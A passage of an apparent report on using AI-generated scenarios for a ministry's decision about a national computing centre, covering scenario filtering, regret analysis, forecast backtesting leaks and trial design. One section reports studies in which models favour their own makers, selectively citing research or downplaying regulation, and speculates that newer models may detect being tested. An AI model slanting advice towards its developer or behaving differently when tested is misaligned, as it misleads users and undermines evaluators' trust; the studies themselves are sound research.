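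Research on product ideas gives some support for this. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared people's and AI's ideas for products that students would buy for under $50. On average, customers were more willing to buy the products AI proposed, but the AI's ideas were more alike. Giving the model varied constraints or roles increased the variety, and so did pooling ideas from different companies' models. Having people identify unmet needs and AI propose solutions worked particularly well. In the ministry's version, people choose the drivers and models write the events.

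The same study found that a pool of ideas covered a wider range as it grew from 100 to 1,000, though AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. So the ministry can reasonably generate many scenarios to search a wide range of possibilities, as long as it narrows them down afterwards. Product ideas are an imperfect analogy because a company needs only one excellent product, while the ministry needs a set of scenarios that work together.

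Suppose the tool uses one model from each of three companies, and each model writes ten scenarios for each of the eight combinations, for a total of 240. Agreement among the three models shouldn't be treated as agreement among three experts, because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

The tool then checks every scenario against written rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote such rules for Polyscene's scenarios about wars. One allows an attack only if one of the two countries has already put pressure on the other. Another allows a concession only if the other country has applied pressure or the two were already hostile. The ministry's rules might be that a centre can't open before it has a power supply, and that a treaty can't limit computing power until governments have a way to measure it. If each story comes with a dated list of events, a program can check these rules without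 a language model.

A badly written rule could exclude a scenario that might really happen, so someone should read a sample of the rejected scenarios. To find objections that no rule covers, the ministry could ask a language model why a scenario might not be plausible, as Fazer's staff did. Fazer also had outside experts review the descriptions and the data behind them.

Every statement about the present needs a source. Unum, the British benefits provider, asked the model for arguments for and against an assumption, with links to the documents, which staff then read. The ministry should also mark which statements about the future are assumptions and which are invented details. Otherwise readers may believe an invented figure for electricity use in 2032 because the figure for today is correct.

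### Merging near-duplicates

Two scenarios are near-duplicates for the ministry if they affect its options in the same way for the same reasons, even if they share no wording. This test reduces the eight combinations to four scenarios. If demand disappoints, it hardly matters whether suppliers sell freely or what governments agree, so four combinations become one scenario, "Slump". If demand grows and governments limit the largest systems, they will probably control who gets chips anyway, so those two combinations become "Limits". The remaining two are "Shortage", in which suppliers restrict sales, and "Plenty", in which they don't.

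Climate research shows what can happen if nobody does this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, collects scenarios that research teams choose to submit. *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, from the Norwegian research institute CICERO, reports that 42% of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C came from a single computer model, which cuts emissions relatively slowly at first. The median scenario cut greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030, but without that model the median cut was 50%. Governments had used the 43% figure in an international climate plan, so a widely quoted target depended partly on how many scenarios one team had submitted.

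Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, propose giving each scenario a weight equal to

relevance × quality ÷ similarity,

where the last term is larger for a scenario that closely resembles others. When they weighted the 1.5°C scenarios by diversity, the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088, though median peak warming barely changed. The ministry will read only four scenarios, so it can merge them by hand. It should keep the discarded versions, because one of the 120 slump stories may contain a cause nobody had considered.

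Trimming a set of scenarios can change the decision. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) cites an airport study in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. The ministry's choice between building and leasing is very similar to the airport's. A study of a large dam in Tanzania, *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, also found important differences between the designs favoured by different groups of scenarios. However, when McPhail and colleagues ran their own test on a simulated town that pollutes a lake, different sets of scenarios gave very different scores for how robust each pollution policy was but ranked the policies in much the same order.

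Eker and Kwakkel (2018) found more robust strategies when they chose scenarios for policy relevance and variety than when they used a single reference scenario. This supports using a varied set, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety rather than from having more than one scenario. The ministry should repeat its comparison with one scenario removed or another added, and check whether the best option stays the same.

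### Comparing the options by regret

Officials now score each option in each scenario, using one scale for money, research and security. These scores are invented.

| | Shortage | Plenty | Slump | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 10 | 2 | −6 | 4 |
| **Lease in stages** | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between the best score any option gets in that scenario and its own score. In a slump, waiting scores 3 and building scores −6, so building has a regret of 9.

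| | Shortage | Plenty | Slump | Limits | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| **Lease in stages** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Wait** | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

A ministry that wants to minimize its largest regret would lease. If the four scenarios are equally likely, leasing also has the highest average score, at 3.75, compared with 2.5 for building and 1.75 for waiting.

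Now suppose the ministry had skipped the earlier steps and asked a model for 1,000 scenarios, of which 900 resembled Shortage and the rest were split equally among the other three. If an official averages the scores across them all, building gets 9.0 and leasing about 6.6. Building now looks much better, but the official has treated the share of scenarios as a probability without learning anything about the chance of a shortage.

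Repeating a scenario 900 times doesn't change the largest regret, but a single extreme scenario can. Suppose one of the 1,000 scenarios describes a chip embargo in which a country with its own centre scores 40 and one that leases scores 5. Leasing then has a regret of 35, and the choice depends on a scenario that may be very unlikely. A set of 1,000 scenarios is more likely than a set of four to include one like that.

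Regret also doesn't depend on probability. The largest regret from building is 9 whether the chance of a slump is 50% or 1%. Gong and colleagues found that scenarios draw people's attention to the worst futures, and a table of regrets could make officials focus on those futures even more.

The ministry can avoid this by working out how likely a shortage would have to be for building to beat leasing. Let p be the probability of a shortage, and suppose the other three scenarios are equally likely. Building's scores in those three add up to zero, so its average score is 10p. Leasing averages 7p + (1 − p) × 8/3. The two are equal when p is 8/17, or about 47%. As with the shipping company's berth, officials only have to judge whether the chance of a shortage is clearly above or below that figure.

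Regret has another weakness, which is the reason for fixing the options at the start. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others comes out best. Suppose someone adds a centre twice the size, which scores 17 in Shortage, 0 in Plenty, −15 in Slump and 4 in Limits. Its largest regret is 18, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score in Shortage from 10 to 17, which increases the largest regret of leasing from 3 to 10. Building still has a largest regret of 9, so it now beats leasing, even though the scores for both are unchanged. An official who wanted the original centre could therefore get it by proposing a much larger one.

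### Separate probabilities, and a date for revision

Forecasters should estimate the chance of a shortage before they read the stories. Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after imagining Canada's breakup in detail, and a polished story about a chip embargo could have the same effect. The tool should keep the forecasters' estimates in a separate document, leave probabilities out of the stories, and never display how many scenarios ended in a shortage. Officials would see the estimates next to the scores only when they compare the options. None of the experiments on stories tested this remedy.

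Forecasters will be more accurate on questions about the next year than on the chance of a shortage in 2032. They could estimate the chance that a chip-exporting country will refuse an export licence within twelve months, or that the price of renting a leading chip will fall by a third. The ministry should also watch for these events and decide in advance what it will do if they happen, since it will be tempted to explain away a sign that favours an unwelcome option. For example, it could agree to reconsider building if an exporting country refuses a second licence.

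*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) recommends regular monitoring and revision, among other principles, for governments that use AI to think about the future. These principles are reasoned proposals that have not been tested. Monitoring and revision are especially important for AI strategy, because the OECD's scenario of stalled progress was out of date within a year. A tool makes frequent revision practical. Polyscene, for example, can update its starting situation from recent news and produce a new set of scenarios from the same rules.

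Leasing in stages provides natural dates for revision, because the ministry must decide whether to renew or expand each contract. If nobody checks the signs before then, the ministry pays for flexibility it doesn't use. The score of 7 for leasing in a shortage depends on the ministry securing more capacity before the suppliers restrict sales.

### When the model's maker has a stake

The Limits scenario is about governments restricting AI companies, and an AI company made the model that writes it. A story in which the agreement fails or cripples research would suit many of those companies, and one in which the rules mainly burden smaller rivals might suit a large one. Some model developers also rent out computing power, so they would gain if the ministry leased it.

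There is good evidence that some models favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored how much more favourably each company's models discussed its own controversies than would otherwise be expected, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the theoretical maximum.

| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
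|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No clear evidence of any |

The first four results are far too strong to be luck, though the effects are small. Among those four companies, the newest models were the least biased, which could mean the problem is shrinking or newer models are better at detecting that they are being tested. The study can't show whether the companies intended the bias. Some questions were close to the ministry's subject. In one answer, which the researchers picked because it was unusually favourable, DeepSeek V4 Pro denied that a news report about DeepSeek was a reason to regulate the company more.

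Checking sources alone won't reveal this kind of bias. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models list research relevant to someone choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid, duller one. One relevant paper argues that employees can make their own jobs more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the new job was at Anthropic, its maker, but in only 15% when the person was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Anyone checking the citation would have found a real paper. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models almost never mentioned one. In the same test, OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their maker and Google's showed a slight bias against it. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they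 developed the tests mainly on Claude.

Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from several companies. This should expose favouritism towards any one company, but it won't remove a bias that the models share. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models favoured AI itself. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10%. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials from AI programmes by about 28% more than those from similar computing programmes. If models overestimate the demand for computing power in the same way, Shortage will look more convincing than it should, whichever company's model writes it.

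Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably remove its bias. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of several answers labelled with different models' names, though one model had written them all. Asking the agents to load only what they needed for a fair assessment removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it from both. The ministry should therefore leave company names out of its prompts where it can.

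It can't hide that Limits is about AI companies, but it can test for bias by requesting the same scenario several times and changing only which company the agreement restricts most. If the agreement fails more often when it restricts the model's own maker, officials should discard that model's versions. Comparing AI with another industry, such as medicines, would test for a bias that all the models share, though a difference might instead reflect how regulation works in that industry. People with no tie to an AI company should write the first draft of Limits themselves. These remedies rest on analogy and judgment, since none of the studies tested scenarios about regulation.

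### Confidentiality, harmful detail and editing

The remaining safeguards are based on judgment alone. The ministry's scores show how badly it wants to avoid a shortage, which a supplier negotiating a lease would like to know. Officials who type the scores into a commercial chatbot may be giving them to a company that will bid for the contract. The ministry can send outside models only the drivers, which are public knowledge, and keep the options and scores on its own computers. This also makes it harder for a model to slant a story towards one option. If a driver is sensitive, such as doubts about an ally's reliability, officials can use a downloaded model, even if it is weaker than the best commercial ones.

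Some scenarios could help an attacker. A story about sabotage only has to establish that the centre closes for six months and what that would cost, so it can leave out how the saboteurs got in. Security staff may need that detail, but they can keep it in a separate document with fewer readers. Commercial models may also refuse to write about attacks, so someone should check whether the set is missing scenarios because of refusals.

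People with an interest in the outcome have the most power during editing. Fazer's team wrote roughly six scenarios and then dropped a few that it considered too similar to others or not relevant enough. Whoever does this at the ministry decides which futures the minister will read about. The editors should therefore be a small, named group with nothing to gain from any of the options, and the tool should record every change and the reason for it. The department that would run the centre could correct facts and propose scenarios but not delete any. AI companies could do the same, because they know things that officials don't. The minister could also ask for changes, which should appear in the same record.

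Pérez-Ortiz also wants governments to open this kind of work to public scrutiny, which conflicts with keeping the scores secret. The ministry could publish the drivers and most of the stories when it announces its decision, and release the scores after it has signed the contracts, when disclosure can no longer weaken its position.

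## How can anyone tell whether such a tool works?

The ministry could follow every safeguard and still choose badly, or choose well for reasons unrelated to the tool. In September 2021 the Association of Professional Futurists (APF) surveyed its members and found that many did not evaluate their work or did not know how, although more did or could than it had expected.

The table lists possible tests, from the weakest to the strongest.

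| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Whether informed readers find the scenarios plausible and relevant | Whether anyone decides better |
| Internal checks | Contradictions, duplicates and impossible probabilities | Whether a consistent set has anything to do with the world |
| Backtest | Whether the set contains what happened after a past date | Whether the tool foresaw it or remembered it |
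| Live coverage | Whether the set contains what happens next | Whether that helped anyone |
| Scored signs | Whether short-term forecasts tied to the scenarios are accurate | Whether the signs point to the right distant future |
| Randomised trial | Whether the tool changes people's judgments and choices | Whether those choices turn out well years later |

### Ratings and internal checks

Expert ratings are easy to collect, but experts can miss a weak argument when it is well written, and they can miss faults in the whole set when they read only a small sample. In Kozachek's experiment, experts often mistook sentences by GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, for human writing, although the model used a narrow vocabulary and left many scenarios unfinished.

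*The value of mass produced Covid 19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) evaluates scenarios by how people developed them as well as by what they contain. This is worth copying, because a finished scenario doesn't show whether anyone challenged its assumptions.

The ministry could make raters less swayed by fluent writing by giving them each scenario as a plain list of dated events, with human and AI scenarios mixed together and unlabelled. It could also plant a few contradictions, such as a centre that opens before it has a power supply. If the raters miss half of them, their approval of the other scenarios is weak evidence that those scenarios are sound.

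Software can do the internal checks in minutes. If the tool's forecasts give Shortage 45%, Plenty 40%, Slump 30% and Limits 25%, they must be wrong, because only one of these can happen and the total is 140%. Software can also flag near-duplicate scenarios. The ministry should then run the whole tool several times with the same drivers. If building comes out best in one run and leasing in the next, the choice depends on random variation between runs.

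A tool that fails these checks needs fixing, but passing them is only weak evidence that it works, because a set of scenarios in which every country gives up its army by 2030 could pass them all.

### Why backtests flatter language models

Researchers can run a backtest over five years of events in an afternoon. But a language model trained in 2026 has read about the war in Ukraine, so if someone asks it for scenarios as of January 2021, it may include a Russian invasion because it remembers one. (Polyscene avoided this problem by not using a language model.)

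Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate the effect in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose a forecaster with no memory of the outcome gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

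Zhang and Stadie also trained one copy of a model on news-style reports that stated how certain forecasting questions had turned out, and another copy on the same reports with the outcomes removed. A single report about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01. Sixteen reports improved it by about 0.04, more than twice the lead that superforecasters held over AI systems early in 2026.

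Developers usually publish a training cut-off, the date when a model's training text is supposed to end. A model can't remember an outcome from after its true cut-off. But developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, and the dates aren't exact. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023. When told its cut-off was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

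The release date is a safer limit, since most developers don't retrain a model after releasing it under a given name, though they can still add recent facts to its standing instructions. But by early December 2026, a model released that November can be tested on only a few weeks of events, while the ministry's scenarios cover years.

Researchers often check whether answers leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on questions settled before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie found that this doesn't work. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even when all the questions had been settled after their cut-offs. Training data is more useful for predicting the period just after the cut-off than later months, so a model's scores can be lower on newer questions even if no answers leaked.

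A sudden jump in accuracy at the cut-off is better evidence of a leak. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time and found a jump at its December 2025 cut-off, though only 60 of the questions came from before that date. They found no significant jump for three other models at their own cut-offs, but the test could have missed a modest leak.

A tool that searches the web can also find the answers to the questions it is being tested on. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave away the answer. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The researchers had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search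 had returned a page that gave away the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.11 with pages that leaked strong hints or the answer.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved before the events. These copies exclude later edits, but someone still has to choose which ones the model reads, and a search engine built today may favour pages that became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

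The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model has information that the test is taking place in 2025 and includes only settled questions, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another.

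According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore later events fails because the model can't reliably identify when it learned something. The paper's remedy is to split the model's reasoning into separate claims, check the date of each, and base the answer only on the valid ones. A scenario tool that already attaches a source to every driver could do something similar.

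Another solution is to train models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of small models, each trained on text up to a given year, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes one trained on text up to 1999. These models can be tested on later events without having seen the outcomes, but they are much weaker than current models. A good result would support the tool's procedure but wouldn't show how the tool performs with the model the ministry would use.

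Live questions are safer because nobody knows the answers yet. ForecastBench and a similar benchmark, FutureX, collect them, according to *OracleProto* (2026). FutureX also publishes its old questions, with a warning that newer models' training data may include the answers. The ministry can run a live test by publishing date-stamped scenarios, much as Csaszar and colleagues archived their Kickstarter predictions. But scenarios for 2031 will take five years to check, and the tool will be obsolete by then.

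Backtests can still reveal gross failures. If a tool misses a major event even though its model was trained on accounts of it, the tool will probably miss unfamiliar events too. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers list the leaks that remain in any test they report.

### Coverage and the size of the set

Scenarios aren't forecasts, as the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* notes, so some planners object to any comparison with events. This is a good defence of a single scenario that didn't come true, but a poor one of a set that contained nothing like what happened, since the set was supposed to prepare people for it.

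Coverage measures this, but anyone can raise it by adding scenarios. The ministry's three drivers have two values each, so a set of all eight combinations must include the right one. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) makes the same point about sets of answers to ordinary questions: coverage is highest when the system returns every candidate it has.

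A fairer test compares the tool's scenarios with the same number produced by a simpler method, such as giving the same model a single prompt. In this invented example, ten important events happened after the tools wrote their scenarios.

| Scenarios in each set | Events in the tool's set | Events in the simple set | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

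The tool with the lowest coverage is the only one worth buying and the only one whose scenarios a minister could read.

Evaluators should report what share of the predicted events happened as well as the number of scenarios, because one scenario can contain any number of events. A single scenario in which all 15 pairs of countries in Polyscene's backtest went to war would have covered all three real wars, but only 3 of its 15 predicted events would have come true. Polyscene's share was 3 out of 5.

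The result also depends on what counts as a match. When Abdelwahed and colleagues allowed four events in each scenario, they got five scenarios that together included all three wars. When they allowed seven, they got 11 scenarios, some with two wars but none with all three. Coverage is therefore 100% if each war counts separately, and zero if one scenario must contain them all. To keep a vague line about "rising tensions" from matching almost any year, evaluators should choose the standard before the events happen and have people who didn't build the tool apply it.

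Coverage can also rise because a model explores more widely or because its individual attempts improve. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures both the chance that at least one of a model's attempts at a reasoning problem is right and the average success rate of its attempts. If only the first rises, the model is exploring more widely, which may be enough for a planner searching for overlooked futures.

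### Turning early signs into dated questions

Each scenario comes with early signs, which the ministry can turn into questions with a clear answer and a date. For example, "Suppliers become less willing to sell" is too vague to score, so the ministry could instead ask, "Will an exporting country refuse a licence for chips ordered by this ministry before 31 December 2027?"

The tool, or the forecasters working with it, should state how likely the sign is if the scenario is coming and how likely it is otherwise. Suppose they put the chance of Shortage at 30%. They think a refused licence is 60% likely within the year if Shortage is coming, and 15% likely if it isn't. The overall chance of a refusal is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 28.5%, and anyone can score that forecast at the end of the year.

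These figures also show whether the sign matters. After a refusal, the chance of Shortage would be 0.18 ÷ 0.285, or 63%. Without one, it would fall to 0.12 ÷ 0.715, or 17%. Building beats leasing when the chance of Shortage is above about 47%, so a refusal would change the ministry's choice from leasing to building. If both chances were below 47%, the sign wouldn't matter to the decision because the ministry would lease either way.

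One sign is almost no evidence of whether the tool works, because an event with a 28.5% chance happens fairly often. The ministry needs dozens of signs, and they shouldn't all depend on the same event. Suppose 20 signs all depend on whether one trade dispute ends this year, and the chance of that is 50%. A tool that answers 50% each time scores 0.25. A tool that answers as if a settlement were certain scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. In a contest among several tools, the winner will probably be an overconfident one that happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since such a tool is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

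An average score can also hide skill at predicting the rare events that scenarios are often about. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who is somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses but knows nothing about the rare events scores about 0.10, and lower scores are better. A ministry that fears an embargo would want the first forecaster, so it should score forecasts of rare and common events separately.

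Good calibration isn't enough either, because a forecaster can achieve it without learning anything about the case at hand. If 100 cardinals meet to elect one of themselves pope and she gives each a 1% chance, her calibration is perfect, since exactly one in a hundred will win.

Even accurate forecasts of refused licences wouldn't show that refusals lead to a lasting shortage.

### A randomised trial of users

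None of the tests so far involves anyone making a decision. To find out whether the tool improves decisions, researchers have to give it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Everyone would receive the same briefing papers and meet in groups of ten for the same length of time.

| Group | What it works with | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The briefing papers and a discussion | The effect of scenarios from that of time and talk |
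| Forecast | Probabilities for the main events | The effect of stories from that of numbers |
| Human-led workshop | Scenarios the group builds with a facilitator | The tool from the ordinary method |
| AI tool | Finished scenarios from the tool | The effect of the tool's text alone |
| Tool plus people | Its own drivers first, then the tool's drafts | The effect of taking part |

If the last group does no better than the fourth, the ministry can save its staff a lot of work. If the forecast group does as well as either of those groups, the ministry may not need the stories.

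Each participant would then decide privately on several cases, such as a computing centre, a safety rule and a research budget. Using several cases avoids the main weakness of the experiment on 348 people, which had only one pair of startups.

To measure calibration, researchers would ask participants for 90% ranges for about 20 quantities that will be known within a year. Counting only how many ranges contain the answer would reward absurdly wide ranges, so the interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the answer to the nearest end of the range. Lower scores are better. If the answer is 22, a range of 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 2, or 50, while a range of 8 to 23 scores 15 and a range of 0 to 100 scores 100.

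To measure robustness, the researchers would score each person's choice in a set of futures that no participant has seen. Someone unconnected with the tool should write these futures, because testing choices against the tool's own scenarios would favor the tool. The researchers should report both the average and the worst results.

Six months later, participants would receive new evidence and could revise their decisions. Some of it should undermine the original choice and some should be irrelevant, to test whether participants change their minds only when they have good reason to. Phadnis and colleagues did not follow their transport experts after the workshops, and they list how long the effect of scenarios lasts as a question for future research.

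Experts would also rate the written decisions without knowing which group produced them. Fluent AI prose or a mention of "the Slump scenario" would reveal the group, so an editor should first rewrite every decision in the same short format. The experts should judge each decision by what people knew at the time.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers describe the size of an effect in standard deviations. If experts rate decisions from 0 to 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.3 is a difference of 4.5 points. That is a modest improvement, but it could easily be worth more than the tool costs.

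Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If participants work alone, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3²,

or about 175. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

People who spend a day in the same workshop influence one another, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent people. If the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the formula used earlier for similar scenarios shows that they count as 10 ÷ 1.9, or about 5.3, independent people. Each arm of the trial needs the equivalent of 175 independent people, which takes 175 ÷ 5.3, or about 33 workshops, with about 330 people. The five arms together need about 165 workshops and 1,650 people.

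Most studies of scenarios have been far smaller. Parolin's experiment had 28 people in one group and 19 in the other, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.83 standard deviations or larger. Few training courses or software tools improve judgment that much.

The true difference between two good methods will often be smaller than 0.3. Detecting a difference of 0.15 takes four times as large a sample, about 1,330 people in 133 workshops in each arm. If each workshop makes one joint decision, as a ministry would, it produces only one score, so detecting even a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 workshops in each arm.

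Researchers with less money should start with two arms, perhaps the human-led workshop and the tool plus people. That trial would need 66 workshops. They should also name one main measure in advance. Five arms allow ten comparisons on every measure, so some differences will probably look impressive by chance.

Senior officials won't attend 165 workshops, so most participants would have to be junior staff, managers or students. They wouldn't bear the consequences of a bad choice. Phadnis and colleagues mention this limitation even for their transport experts, who weren't accountable for their recommendations.

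### When decisions are few and outcomes slow

A country might decide on a national computing centre once a decade. Suppose ten ministries made such a decision with the tool and ten made one without it. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to put the average ministry with the tool ahead of 90% of those without it. An effect that large is unrealistic, so researchers have to rely on proxies that they can measure sooner or more often.

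| Proxy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Smaller decisions of the same kind, such as renewing a contract for computing power | The stakes are lower and the future is nearer |
| Old decisions with the names removed | People and models may recognise them |
| The reasons officials give for a choice, recorded before and after | New reasons aren't always better ones |
| Preparations made before a shock | A ministry may also have paid for shocks that never came |
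| Whether a long scenario is still on track after a year or two | A scenario can leave its path and return |

The reasons for a decision are worth recording because a scenario can affect someone's thinking even when the decision stays the same. Phadnis and colleagues suggest recording them when an expert recommends the same investment as before but for different reasons. For example, an official who still wants to lease, but now insists on a right to expand the contract, may have learned something that a count of changed decisions would miss.

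Climate research has used the last proxy. *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C* (2022) selected the IPCC scenarios whose growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry best matched the record from 2005 to 2020 and official projections to 2050. The median warming in those scenarios was 2.2°C by 2100. The ministry could also mark scenarios that are already diverging from events, but it shouldn't delete them, because AI progress could slow for a year and then speed up, and half of the climate check relied on projections that may be wrong.

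Smaller decisions are probably the most useful proxy, because there are enough of them for a proper trial. Suppose 40 public bodies each listed ten coming decisions about AI, such as which system to buy or how long a contract to sign, and picked five at random to make with the tool. That would give 200 decisions with the tool and 200 without, and each body would serve as its own comparison. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a small version of this design, in which each of 303 people faced three decisions, one with no prediction, one with a human expert's and one with an AI's. The trial could also measure the narrowing described in that paper's title by asking officials to list the futures they considered before each decision.

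Staff might carry habits from decisions made with the tool into those made without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The trial also couldn't prove that the tool would help with a decision as large as a national computing centre. But if raters saw no difference across 400 smaller decisions, the ministry would need a good reason to trust the tool with a large one.
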